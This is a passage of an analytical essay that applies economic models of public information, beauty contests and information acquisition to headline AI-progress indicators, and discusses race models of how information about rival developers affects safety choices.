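Svensson described two shortcuts that people might take, which have opposite effects. A manager might treat all beliefs beyond some level as equal to the last one she worked out. If managers in the example stop at the third level, they give the score a weight of 0.39 and V is −0.246, slightly better than silence. The score does more harm than good only if they reach at least the fourth level. Alternatively, a manager might make her own estimate of progress and then assume that everyone else will follow the headline. That gives the score a weight of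 0.8, and V falls to −0.65, a typical miss of 8 points. Svensson saw no clear reason to think either shortcut more plausible. The weaker-than-predicted responses that Baeriswyl and Cornand found in the laboratory fit the first better.

### Acting on information without publishing it

So far, an authority that knows something about θ can only publish it or keep quiet, but a central bank can also change interest rates. James and Lawler (2007) added this kind of policy action to Morris and Shin's model in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2011. They found that if the authority follows the best possible rule for acting on its information, publishing that information lowers welfare for all values of r, α and β, unless somebody's information is perfect.

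Suppose the benchmark score goes to the government instead of the newspapers. The government provides shared computing, which reduces what each company needs to spend, and everyone knows that the amount is a fifth of the score. Managers set their budgets before they see how much it has provided. If actual progress is 50 and the score is 60, the government provides 12 points' worth, and the right budget falls from 50 to 38.

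A manager whose trial gave 50 has no better guess for the government's score, so she expects it to be 50 too. She therefore expects 10 points' worth of computing and budgets 40. Errors in the trials cancel out, so the average budget is also 40, which is 2 points too high. Managers would make the same error if they weighed the score purely by its accuracy. If the government published the score, everyone would work out the 12 points' worth of computing and subtract it from the 55 they would otherwise spend on average. The average budget would be 43, or 5 points too high. V is −0.20 when the government acts without publishing the score and −0.3125 when it publishes.

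The government's rule gives its own information the right weight, here a fifth, and leaves managers no shared number to coordinate on. The government must not go beyond that weight. If it tried to cover everything it thought companies needed, managers would expect to need nothing more and would ignore their trials, so everyone would miss by the full error in the government's score, typically 10 points.

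Acting silently also beats publishing in the case Svensson relied on. When the score is as precise as a trial, publishing gives a V of −0.17 and acting silently gives −0.125. James and Lawler found the same ranking with a different payoff. Under that payoff, people coordinate less than is best for society, and better public information always helps when there is no policy.

Kohlhas (2017), in *An Informational Rationale for Action over Disclosure*, accepted the result but thought that James and Lawler had misidentified its cause by stressing that policy gives public and private information better relative weights. Kohlhas showed that an authority can also shift those weights by publishing a deliberately blurred figure, but the blurring adds an error to everyone's decisions. An authority that acts can instead respond as weakly as it likes to its exact information. On this account, the argument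 doesn't depend on people wanting to match one another, and it applies to many situations in which publishing everything falls short of the best outcome.

The result depends heavily on managers not seeing the action. If they see 12 points' worth of computing before they set their budgets, and they know the rule, they can infer that the score was 60. V is then −0.3125, just as if the government had published the score. Kohlhas acknowledged that when current policy reveals everything and expected policy doesn't matter, there is nothing left to withhold. He replied that people usually care about future policy too, and that announcements generally tell them more than current policy does. *Observing and shaping the market* (Cornand, Baeriswyl and Ziliotto, 2019) models a central bank that learns about the economy by watching the market it also influences. When people can see what the bank does,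 taking no action may be best. An earlier version (Baeriswyl, Cornand and Ziliotto, 2018) found full transparency best if the harm from prices differing between firms gets the weight that standard theory implies.

The case that public information does harm is also weaker when policymakers can only partly hide what they know. *Optimal policy intervention, constrained obfuscation and the social value of public information* (2014) reports that more precise public information can then raise welfare, even if their policy is the best available.

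James and Lawler listed other limits of their model. Their authority is the only source of public information, which they concede is unrealistic, and it can adjust its policy instrument without loss. They considered this second assumption a fair description of monetary policy but less so of other policies. The authority must also commit to a rule that everyone knows, since the model has no determinate solution if the authority decides case by case. Kohlhas partly addressed the first limit by letting people also learn from a market outcome. In that model, acting silently still did better than publishing, though it no longer achieved the best possible result. The published article, Kohlhas (2020), is more guarded than the draft and sets out conditions under which action alone is best and others under which disclosure alone is best.

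Applying any of this to AI is inference, and the fit looks poor. METR can publish its time-horizon chart or withhold it, but it has no tax or interest rate to adjust. In Kohlhas's basic model, full publication is better than either silence or blurring for bodies without such instruments, such as statistical offices and news services, although the inefficiency in that model comes from how people learn from the market, not from a wish to match each other. Governments do have instruments, but they mostly act on AI through published rules. Companies read those rules before they plan, and may take a sudden tightening as a sign that officials know something alarming. The argument fits better where a government can prepare quietly, for instance by strengthening its own cyber defences after a confidential test of a new model.

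## Which AI actors want to move together, and whether society gains when they do

Svensson accepted Morris and Shin's way of measuring welfare, which puts no value on people matching one another. Other economists questioned that measure. If society gains from matching, the extra weight that managers give a benchmark score may be justified, and could even be too small.

Suppose the managers' companies do business with each other and their AI systems have to exchange orders and invoices. A company that spends much more or much less than its partners wastes money, because its systems don't fit theirs. Each manager's best response is the same as before, so she still gives the score a weight of 0.5. An outsider who saw only the budgets couldn't tell these companies from ones that merely compete to match. But here no company gains from matching at another's expense, and a shared score helps by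 bringing the budgets together.

Angeletos and Pavan show that in this situation the weights people choose are the best possible for the group, however strongly they want to match. More accurate information, public or private, always helps.

### How much matching society would choose

To judge whether people rely too heavily on public signals, Angeletos and Pavan imagine a planner who can tell everyone how to use their signals but can't collect the signals or pass them on. The planner could get the same result by changing r, how much people want to match each other, and letting them choose for themselves. Angeletos and Pavan call the r that would make people choose well the *socially optimal degree of coordination*. People rely too much on public signals if their actual r is higher than this, and too little if it is lower.

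The planner has to weigh a wrong average budget against scattered budgets. In *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012) write society's loss as the average squared distance between people's actions and the average action ā, plus λ times (θ − ā)², where λ is the relative weight on shared error. With λ at 1, this equals Morris and Shin's measure. A wrong average matters more than scatter when λ is above 1, and less when it is below 1.

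If everyone gives the public signal a weight of w, the expected loss is

(1 − w)²/β + λw²/α

Raising w reduces the first term, which comes from scattered private errors, and increases the second, which comes from common noise. The sum is smallest when

w = α/(α + λβ)

People put a weight of α/(α + (1 − r)β) on the public signal. The planner's formula has λ in place of 1 − r, so the planner's r is 1 − λ, and people give the public signal more weight than is good for society exactly when λ is greater than 1 − r. Anyone with a positive r still overweights the public signal relative to its precision, but society may benefit from this.

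In every row of the table, the score is a quarter as precise as a trial and r is 3/4, so the managers' behavior doesn't change from row to row. Losses are in squared points of budget.

| Relative cost of shared error (λ) | Best weight on the score | Weight managers give it | Loss without the score | Loss with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 25 | 8.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 12.5 |
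| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 25 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 25 | 56.3 |

The score halves the loss when λ is a quarter and more than doubles it when λ is 2. An observer can't infer λ from the managers' behaviour, so even someone who knew r and both precisions exactly couldn't tell whether the score reduces or increases the loss.

Baeriswyl and Cornand find that silence beats disclosure when

α/β < λ − 2(1 − r)

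For the managers, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is λ − 1/2, so publishing the score does more harm than good only if λ is above 3/4. A high λ also weakens Svensson's reply that official information is usually better than private information. When λ is 2, publishing nothing is better even than publishing a score 1.4 times as precise as the trials. Svensson's bound for when a slightly better signal does harm changes from one-eighth to λ/8, for any λ up to 4.

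### Economies in which matching pays

Angeletos and Pavan's main example of useful matching is a new sector in which one company's investment makes the others' more profitable, perhaps because a larger sector attracts suppliers and skilled workers. Suppose a company's return on each unit it invests is three quarters of θ plus a quarter of the average investment. Companies then have an r of 1/4, and if they all knew θ, each would invest θ. The group would do better if each invested 1.5 times θ, but no company counts the benefit of its own investment to the others.

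The planner's r in this example is 1/2, twice that of the companies. When information is imperfect, companies give a public signal more weight than its precision alone justifies, but less than would be best for society. More accurate public news therefore always raises welfare, even when it makes total investment more volatile. Economists use the same model for the adoption of new technologies.

Hellwig (2005), in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, models companies that set their prices before they know how much money people will have to spend. Each company has a private signal about the money supply, and all see a public one. A company that prices itself far above the rest loses customers, so companies want their prices close together and overweight the public signal. Errors in the public signal can then make total output less steady, as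 Morris and Shin feared.

Scattered prices are wasteful too. If one of two equally costly products is cheaper only because its maker misjudged the money supply, customers buy too much of it and too little of the other. Hellwig proves that in his model this waste always matters more than unsteady output, so a more accurate public signal always raises welfare. Companies even give the public signal too little weight, because each ignores that relying on its private signal makes its price harder for others to predict.

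Hellwig's result is extreme in terms of λ, which is (1 − r) divided by the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1%. If that loss is 5% and r is 3/4, λ is only 0.05, and the best weight on a public signal a quarter as precise as the private one is 0.83.

Hellwig also put his own model, the investment model and Morris and Shin's into one framework. If people would act well knowing θ, more accurate public or private information always helps when λ is between (1 − r)/2 and 2(1 − r). For managers with an r of 3/4, that range is 1/8 to 1/2. A more accurate score can do harm when λ is above the range. When λ is below it, more accurate trials can do harm because they lead managers to rely on evidence that makes their budgets differ more.

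Morris and Shin's case, in which matching is worth nothing to society, is therefore one of several possibilities. Angeletos and Pavan point out that nobody had yet derived it from a proper model of financial markets, and Hellwig notes that Morris and Shin cite Keynes's beauty contest without modelling the trading. So the zero-sum assumption is plausible for speculation, but unproven even there.

### Four groups of AI actors

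These models weren't developed with AI in mind. The values of r and λ in the next table are guesses based on what each group gains by matching and how much harm a shared mistake would do. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on them. As before, the headline score is a quarter as precise as the actors' private evidence.

| Actor and decision | r | λ | Weight they give the score | Best weight | Silence beats publishing if the score's precision, relative to private evidence, is below |
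|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund managers trading AI shares | 0.9 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| AI developers choosing how fast to go | 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Companies buying AI tools they can drop | 0.4 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | never |
| Companies replacing staff with AI | 0.4 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Governments, if slowing down alone is useless | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.83 | never |
| Governments, if a shared mistake is permanent | 0.9 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 1.8 |

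Morris and Shin's model best fits fund managers, who have clients to please and shares to resell. A pension fund that plans to hold its shares for twenty years has less reason to care what other investors think, so r varies considerably even among investors. When two traders try to outguess each other, one's gain is the other's loss, which suggests that λ is about 1.

If AI share prices decide how many data centres get built, and borrowed money pays for them, a wrong average price also hurts lenders, suppliers and employees who never bet on the shares. That pushes λ above 1. But data centres, power lines and trained engineers can make one another more profitable, as in the investment example, and that pushes λ below 1. Angeletos and Pavan caution that financial markets and investment spillovers can produce similar behaviour but have different effects on welfare. The same AI headline could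 therefore do harm through share trading and good through construction.

AI developers have the best private evidence, so they give less weight to public numbers. Their r depends on the decision. A developer that holds back while its rivals advance may lose customers, staff and funding, so r is probably high for the pace of research. For sales of computing power, r may be negative. Angeletos and Pavan find that when companies compete by choosing how much to supply, better public information can reduce their total profits if r is below −1. That result leaves out customers, who might benefit from the lower prices.

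λ is plausibly high for the pace of research. If every developer shortens its safety tests because the same score makes rivals look close behind, several companies may release models with similar faults at once, with no slower, more careful developer to show what they missed. But when a company is deciding whether to hold back a finished model for further tests, its restraint may achieve little if rivals release something equivalent. λ is lower for that decision, and a shared signal for caution would be useful.

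Companies that only use AI probably care less about matching each other. A law firm that tries an AI assistant learns how well it handles the firm's own documents, and AI's value differs from firm to firm, whereas the model uses a single θ for everyone. Still, directors do ask why a competitor has adopted something and they haven't, and matching has real value when trading partners need compatible systems. If a company can cancel a subscription when the tools disappoint, λ is about 1 at most, and with r below 1/2 the score does no net harm.

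Dismissals are harder to reverse. If a whole industry stops training junior staff because an inflated score convinced its managers that AI could do the work, firms will find few trained people to hire when the mistake becomes clear, and no competitor will have kept its own. In this example, raising λ to 2 is enough to make publishing the score harmful, even though r is only 0.4. Morris and Shin's result requires people to care more about matching than about being right, but this condition is unnecessary once shared errors do more harm than scattered ones.

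### Governments and a joint slowdown

Governments considering whether to slow AI development together probably have the strongest wish to match each other. A country that slows down alone gives up income, and perhaps military advantage, while others may develop the technology anyway. The last two rows of the table use the same r for these governments but different values of λ, which lead to opposite conclusions about a headline number.

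The best case for a low λ is that a scattered response wastes effort. If half the countries with large AI industries slow down, they delay their own work without making the world much safer. Several governments may each suspect that AI is becoming dangerous and still do nothing, because each expects the others to do nothing. Better private evidence wouldn't help them much. They need a signal that all of them have seen and know the others have seen, and a prominent indicator can provide one even if it is fairly inaccurate. With λ at 0.05, they give the indicator too little weight, 0.71 instead of 0.83. If the indicator proves wrong, they can end the slowdown together.

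The best argument for a high λ is that when countries act together, they lose the comparison that would expose a mistake. If one country slows down needlessly, its neighbours' progress soon shows what it is missing, but if they all slow down, nobody sees that medicines arrived years late, and new agencies and treaties may outlast the reasons for them. Relying on the same number can also make governments complacent together. If the headline indicator is too low, a government whose own tests are alarming may do nothing because the others seem calm, and any disaster that follows might be impossible to undo. On this view, differing national policies limit the harm from a bad indicator.

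Both arguments depend on whether governments can undo their actions. A six-month pause with a fixed end date has a fairly low λ, and a permanent ban has a high one. But continuing as before is also a joint choice, and if the danger is real it may be the least reversible one. A supporter of a slowdown can therefore accept a high λ and conclude that the harmful shared error is trusting a reassuring headline. The theory can't settle this because it treats errors in the two directions as equally bad.

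The model also fits governments less well than it fits investors. It assumes so many actors that none can move the average, whereas two or three governments could decide whether a slowdown succeeds. It also assumes that r is below 1, which guarantees a single equilibrium. Angeletos and Pavan note that several equilibria can exist if the wish to match is stronger than this, and that more precise public information makes multiple equilibria more likely while more precise private information makes them less likely. A slowdown that works only if everyone joins looks closer to such a case. Either everyone slowing or nobody slowing could then be an equilibrium, and the value of a headline would depend mainly on which of the two it brought about.

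Governments might also cooperate without matching each other's actions. *The IAEA Solution*, which analyses rivals whose technologies create shared risks, describes a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the gap between them. A headline indicator that mismeasured this gap could undermine such a pact even if it was accurate about the overall pace of progress.

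### When accurate news does harm

In the cases so far, errors in a signal caused the damage. Angeletos and Pavan also describe a case in which perfectly accurate information does harm, because what people would do with full knowledge is already bad for society. They set r to 0 to show that the wish to match plays no part in this harm.

In their example, an investment's return has two sources. Society gains as much as the investor from the first, but only part of what the investor gains from the second. For AI, the first source might be how useful a new model is to customers. The second might be the profit from being first, much of which a company takes from its rivals.

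Suppose a company would otherwise invest nothing, but learns that being first would earn it 10 on every unit it invests, of which 7 comes at other people's expense. In the model, investing k units costs k²/2, so the company's best choice is to invest 10 units, at a cost of 50. It earns 100 and other people lose 70, so society gains 30 before the cost of investing. After that cost, society is 20 worse off than if the company had never heard the news.

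Accurate information about the investor's gain helps society if less than half of that gain comes at other people's expense. If more than half does, greater accuracy does harm, whether the information is public or private. Accurate news about the socially useful part helps in either case. Angeletos and Pavan took this as a possible argument for central banks to be ambiguous about distortions in the economy, as opposed to its real productivity.

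By analogy, society would benefit from publishing a test of how well AI reads medical scans, but it might not benefit from publishing a ranking that shows a competitor is a few weeks from the lead. Most headline indicators convey both kinds of information, because a score that measures a model's ability also shows which developer is ahead.

### What racers learn about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

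A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When no team knows its own capability or any rival's, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 each choose a safety level of 1/2.

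A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second-place team divided by e, up to full safety. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
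|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is always safest, even though the information is accurate. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge when μ is high, meaning that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. A reckless team can then win under private knowledge only if both teams are weak, which is unlikely, while under public knowledge the teams need only be close. Public knowledge is safer when μ and e are both low. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in some races and keep it secret in others, but they concede that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need.

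*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) takes an earlier model, in which the team with the highest score always wins, and applies it to two states while allowing for luck. A parameter called *decisiveness* (m) sets how reliably the better performer wins. When m is 1, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 52% by cutting its safety by a tenth of the maximum. When m is 6, the same cut raises it to about 65%.

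When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot (e = 0.9, μ = 1.44), that ranking reverses at m = 6. When the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, both sides choose even less safety, because each bears only part of the harm it does. Knowing nothing remains at least as safe as knowing one's own capability, but AI developers can hardly avoid knowing theirs.

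Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical examples. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the Americans launched their own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, assembled its first bomb in 1979, and did not set off a race. Their example of dangerous private knowledge is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

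These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to show its effects. The American build-up in the missile race could also plausibly be read as an overreaction to a public signal, Khrushchev's badly inflated boast. The race models can't represent such an overreaction, because they assume that whatever teams learn about capability is correct. They therefore describe the harm that accurate indicators could do in a race, while Morris and Shin's model describes the harm from errors that everyone shares. A headline score that wrongly showed two rivals to be level might do both kinds of harm.

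News that a laggard has caught up may be the most dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of great-power competition, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Both sides can learn from a headline score that this has happened.

It therefore matters how decisive the AI race is, or seems. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. They think states believe it is high when those states expect quick progress or feel sure of the key technical facts. During the atomic bomb project, early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. Once the uncertainty shrank, spending rose sharply and secrecy followed. A smooth upward curve like METR's may have a similar effect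 on AI by persuading governments that more computing power reliably produces a lead. That would make the race seem more decisive to them, and so make it more dangerous for them to know how close their rivals are.

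## Private judgements that share sources or are never formed

The calculations so far assume that the errors in managers' trials are unrelated and that the trials cost nothing. Neither assumption fits AI very well. An official's private view of AI progress may come from the same leaderboards and newsletters that other officials read, and a company that could test a new model itself may decide not to.

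### Views that share an error

In their reply to Svensson, Morris and Shin and their co-author Tong considered what happens when a strong conventional wisdom has taken hold but is flawed. Their example has two people who care equally about matching each other and about being right, so r is 1/2. If the two are managers, each one's private view of AI progress is

x = θ + z/2 + ε/2

where z is the mistake in the conventional wisdom, which they share, and ε is a mistake of her own. Suppose each mistake typically comes to 10 points. Half of each enters her view, which therefore typically misses by 7.1 points.

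An official body has two sources. One is independent of the conventional wisdom and is typically off by 10 points. The other contains the mistake z multiplied by ω (omega), which measures how badly the conventional wisdom has contaminated that source. The body can publish its best estimate, which weights both sources by accuracy, or it can publish the independent source alone.

When ω is 1, the body's sources are equally accurate, so its best estimate is their average. In that average z has a weight of one half, as it does in a manager's own view. The published figure and her view are equally accurate, so she estimates θ as the average of the two, and she uses the same average as her guess at the other manager's private view. If the other manager gives their own private view a weight of k, her best weight on hers is 1/4 + k/4, which equals k when k is 1/3.

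| What the body publishes | Typical miss of the published figure | Weight managers give their own views | Typical miss of a decision | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 | 7.1 points | −0.50 |
| Best estimate, ω = 1/2 | 4.5 points | 0 | 4.5 points | −0.20 |
| Best estimate, ω = 1 | 7.1 points | 0.33 | 6.2 points | −0.389 |
| Best estimate, ω = 1.7 | 8.6 points | 0.50 | 6.5 points | −0.42 |
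| Independent source only | 10 points | 0.57 | 5.9 points | −0.347 |

With ω at 1, a published figure that misses by 7.1 points does less good than one that misses by 10. The more accurate figure contains a mistake the managers have already made, and averaging two estimates that share a mistake doesn't reduce it. The conventional wisdom therefore adds its full 5 points of error to each decision, compared with 2.9 points when the body publishes only its independent source.

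Overweighting explains little of this. If the managers had no wish to match each other, their decisions would still miss by 6.1 points with the best estimate and by 5.8 with the independent source. The example supports publishing something that people don't already partly know whenever ω is above about 0.8. It doesn't support publishing nothing, which does worse than every other option in the table.

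Svensson thought 1/2 was a more sensible value for ω. For example, a central bank might average many private views, which would cancel out individual mistakes and leave only the half of z that everyone shares. Combining that average with the independent source gives an estimate so accurate that managers have no reason to use their own views. Morris, Shin and Tong considered the right value open to debate.

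For AI, the answer probably depends on where the public body gets its information, although this is inference. A body that gathered the results of many companies' own trials would resemble Svensson's case. Officials who have no trials of their own and rely on published rankings could easily be more exposed to the conventional wisdom than the managers they advise. An ω of 1 represents this situation, because managers' views contain only half of z.

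Shared sources also make agreement less informative. The average view of ten analysts like those in the example would miss by about 5.2 points, compared with 2.2 if their errors were unrelated. A minister who consults ten people with the same reading list has learned much less than she thinks. Consulting a hundred more would hardly help, because averaging can't remove the 5-point error they all share.

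Public bodies can create this shared error themselves. Morris and Shin (2005) describe a central bank that looks to markets for clues about the economy while its own statements shape what markets believe. The more it shapes those beliefs, the more the clues it gets from markets reflect its own views. In the running example, a score of 60 when progress is really 50 pushes the average budget to 55, and an official who treated those budgets as new evidence would find some support for the inflated score. She could subtract the score's influence if she knew exactly how much weight managers gave it, but that weight depends on r, which nobody observes directly.

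### Research that a public score replaces

Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, lets people choose how accurate their private signals will be, at a cost, before they play Morris and Shin's game. When everyone has chosen a precision of β, one person's gain from a little more precision is

(1 − r)²/[α + (1 − r)β]²

and she stops paying for more when this falls to the cost of the next unit. The gain shrinks as α grows, so a better public signal makes people do less research of their own. Economists call this *crowding out*.

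If every unit of precision costs the same amount c, the precision people choose is

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

until it reaches zero. Each extra unit of public precision removes 1/(1 − r) units of private precision, which is four units when r is 3/4. A public unit displaces more than one private unit because it helps people guess what others will do as well as what is true.

When c is 1/64, managers who see the familiar score (α = 1) choose the familiar trial (β = 4). The last column adds managers' loss from inaccuracy, (1 − r) times their squared miss, to their spending on trials.

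| Typical miss of the score | Typical miss of the trial managers choose | Typical miss of a budget | Managers' total loss, in squared points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 15.6 |
| 14.1 points | 4.1 points | 4.7 points | 14.8 |
| 10 points | 5.0 points | 5.6 points | 14.1 |
| 7.1 points | no trial | 7.1 points | 12.5 |

The budgets become steadily less accurate as the score improves, but the managers are better off because they save more on trials than they lose through inaccuracy. Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis found earlier that welfare always rises with public precision when costs are linear, as they are here. Once the managers stop running trials, a better score does make the budgets more accurate, but its error must fall to 3.5 points before they are as accurate as they were with no score.

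Managers do so much research when there is no score because much of it goes into competing with one another. A slightly better trial is then worth four times as much to the manager who runs it as to the group, and the difference comes from outguessing the other managers. Cutting back on this competition saves money that the group was wasting.

So the gain from a better score depends on the zero-sum assumption, and on nobody outside the group losing when budgets are wrong. In this example, the gain disappears if employees, customers or suppliers lose a third as much from bad budgets as the managers do. If outsiders lose more than that, improving the score does net harm until the trials have stopped altogether. Outsiders could easily lose that much from AI budgets that are too high or too low.

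Ui showed that the linear case is special. With any *convex* cost, meaning that each improvement in a trial costs more than the last, a better public signal can lower welfare. People cut their research by less than in the linear case because the cheap early steps are still worth taking. This preserves more private evidence but saves less money, so the harm that Morris and Shin identified can outweigh the saving.

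If doubling a trial's precision quadruples its cost, more public precision does harm only if r is above 3/4. If it multiplies the cost by eight, the threshold is 2/3, and as costs rise more steeply, it falls towards Morris and Shin's 1/2. Even above the threshold, the harmful range can be narrow. With r at 0.9 and the quadrupling cost, more public precision does harm only while the public signal's typical error is at least 4.8 times that of the trial people would run without it. The cost of testing AI looks convex to me, since letting a few staff try a tool for an afternoon costs almost nothing, while a careful trial across a whole department is expensive.

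People may choose what to learn as well as how precisely to learn it. Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, models this with a cost of learning proportional to how much a person's uncertainty falls. If people don't care what others do, public information replaces private information one for one, and their total knowledge stays the same. If they want to match one another's actions, better public information reduces their private information by more than it adds, so they know less in total.

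In this version, a better public signal can lower welfare even when the wish to match others is weaker than Morris and Shin required. But some public information is always better than none, because people with very little information spend more on research than is efficient. Whether crowding out makes publishing harmful therefore depends on how the cost of research rises with the amount done, which nobody has measured for AI evaluation in the terms these models use.

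Correcting how people use information doesn't guarantee that they will collect the right amount of it, as Colombo, Femminis and Pavan explain in *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (2014). In *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (2025), the same economists study subsidies for investments that benefit other firms, with AI as one example. They find that a suitably designed subsidy can lead firms both to collect information and to use it in society's interest, even though the government can't check what the firms learned.

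Public information can encourage private research as well as crowd it out. Aoyagi's *The Crowding-In Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* shows that news about an asset's value can lead informed traders to do more research, an effect that competes with crowding out. In a laboratory experiment, *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) found that subjects who began with unequal beliefs about which answer was right bought more information beforehand when they were promised free information later. A public AI index might likewise prompt companies to run trials they would not otherwise have considered, by pointing them to models worth testing.

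Outsiders' research also matters to people with inside information. *More is Less* starts from the idea that managers learn from their own company's share price, because outside investors know things that managers don't. If publishing internal figures leads investors to stop gathering outside information, managers learn less from the price. The paper tests this using the introduction of EDGAR, the online database that made American company filings free and immediately available to investors, who had previously relied on mailed reports. An AI developer that learns about its models from independent testers could face the same problem if publishing its own scores led them to test less.

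### Clear signals and accurate ones

Most evidence is neither fully public nor fully private. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, distinguish a signal's *quality* (how close it is to the truth) from its *clarity* (how similarly people interpret it). A leaderboard position is clear even if it is wrong, while a long technical evaluation may be nearly right but leave readers with different impressions.

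Errors that everyone shares count for less among people who want to match one another. If a signal's shared error has variance κ² and each reader adds her own misreading with variance ξ², people treat the signal's variance as (1 − r)κ² + ξ² rather than κ² + ξ². Suppose r is 3/4 and a leaderboard is typically 10 points off, but nobody misreads it. An evaluation is typically only 2 points off, but readers typically misjudge it by 6 points, independently of one another. A manager who cared only about the truth would give the leaderboard a weight of 0.29, but its equilibrium weight is 0.60.

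*Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (Myatt and Wallace, 2012) models people who choose how much effort to put into attending to each of many signals. They attend only to the clearest signals, even if those have poor underlying accuracy, and they use fewer signals the more they want to match one another. This could be one reason discussion of AI progress concentrates on a few charts, though charts are also quicker to read.

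Hellwig and Veldkamp found that people who want to match others also want to know what others know, which can produce more than one equilibrium. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp 2012) works through the simplest case, in which people can either pay to learn θ exactly or keep a shared starting guess.

Suppose the guess typically misses by 10 points and r is 3/4. If nobody else pays to learn the truth, everyone else's budget stays at the guess, so a manager who learned it would move only a quarter of the way towards the truth. Learning is then worth 6.25 squared points to her. If everyone else pays, learning is worth 100. At any price between 6.25 and 100, everybody paying and nobody paying are both equilibria.

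The same reasoning applies to published reports. A manager learns about both AI and her competitors from a report that all of them have read. If nobody else has read it, she learns only about AI, so the report is in effect private evidence even if anyone can download it for free. Managers therefore have less reason to read an obscure report, which can keep it obscure.

*Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) studies extra weight and extra attention together. Each person divides a fixed amount of attention between two sources. With the numbers chosen for the paper's laboratory test, one source has a shared error of typically 14 points, and each reader also misreads it by typically 10 points with no attention and not at all with full attention. The other source has no shared error, but each reader typically misreads it by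 14 points with no attention and by 10 with full attention.

| What people want | Where they look | Weight on the source with the shared error | Typical miss of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Source without shared error | 0.25 | 8.7 points |
| Mostly to match (r = 0.85) | The same, by assumption | 0.43 | 9.4 points |
| Mostly to match (r = 0.85) | Source with shared error | 0.87 | 12.4 points |

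People who want to match others give a shared source more weight even if their attention doesn't change. But they also pay more attention to that source, and reading it closely makes them trust it more. Most of the added weight comes from this shift in attention. Models that hold attention fixed, such as Morris and Shin's, may therefore understate how far people follow a headline, although Baeriswyl and colleagues found a weaker effect among real participants than the theory predicts.

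Whether the shift does harm depends on the measure. People in this model gain from moving together, and their average loss falls by more than half when they all turn to the shared source. By Morris and Shin's measure, which counts only distance from the truth, the same shift does harm, raising the average squared miss by about three quarters. λ expresses this same choice between measures.

### An organisation that stops testing

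An organisation might stop running its own AI tests because a good public index exists. None of these economists studied that decision, so what follows is inferred from their models. Stopping may well be beneficial at first, since the organisation saves money and loses little accuracy while the index is good.

The loss comes when the index goes wrong. In an earlier example, progress climbed from 50 to 70 while the score stayed at 50, and the average budget still reached 60 because managers' trials picked up the change. If they had stopped running trials, the average budget would have stayed at 50. They would also have had nothing to compare with the index, so they could not have noticed that it had stopped tracking progress.

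This would probably happen less readily than the models imply. They contain a single θ, so an index and a trial measure the same thing. But a hospital's own test of an AI tool measures how the tool handles that hospital's records, which no index can do. Tests of general ability are easier to replace with an index, and governments, insurers and investors need those tests most.

Starting to test again could also be harder than stopping. In the example from Hellwig and colleagues, a test is worth 6.25 to a manager when nobody else is testing and 100 when everybody is. An agency that aims only to be right, with an r of 0, would value the same test at 100 even if nobody else were testing.

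## What laboratory experiments show about overweighting

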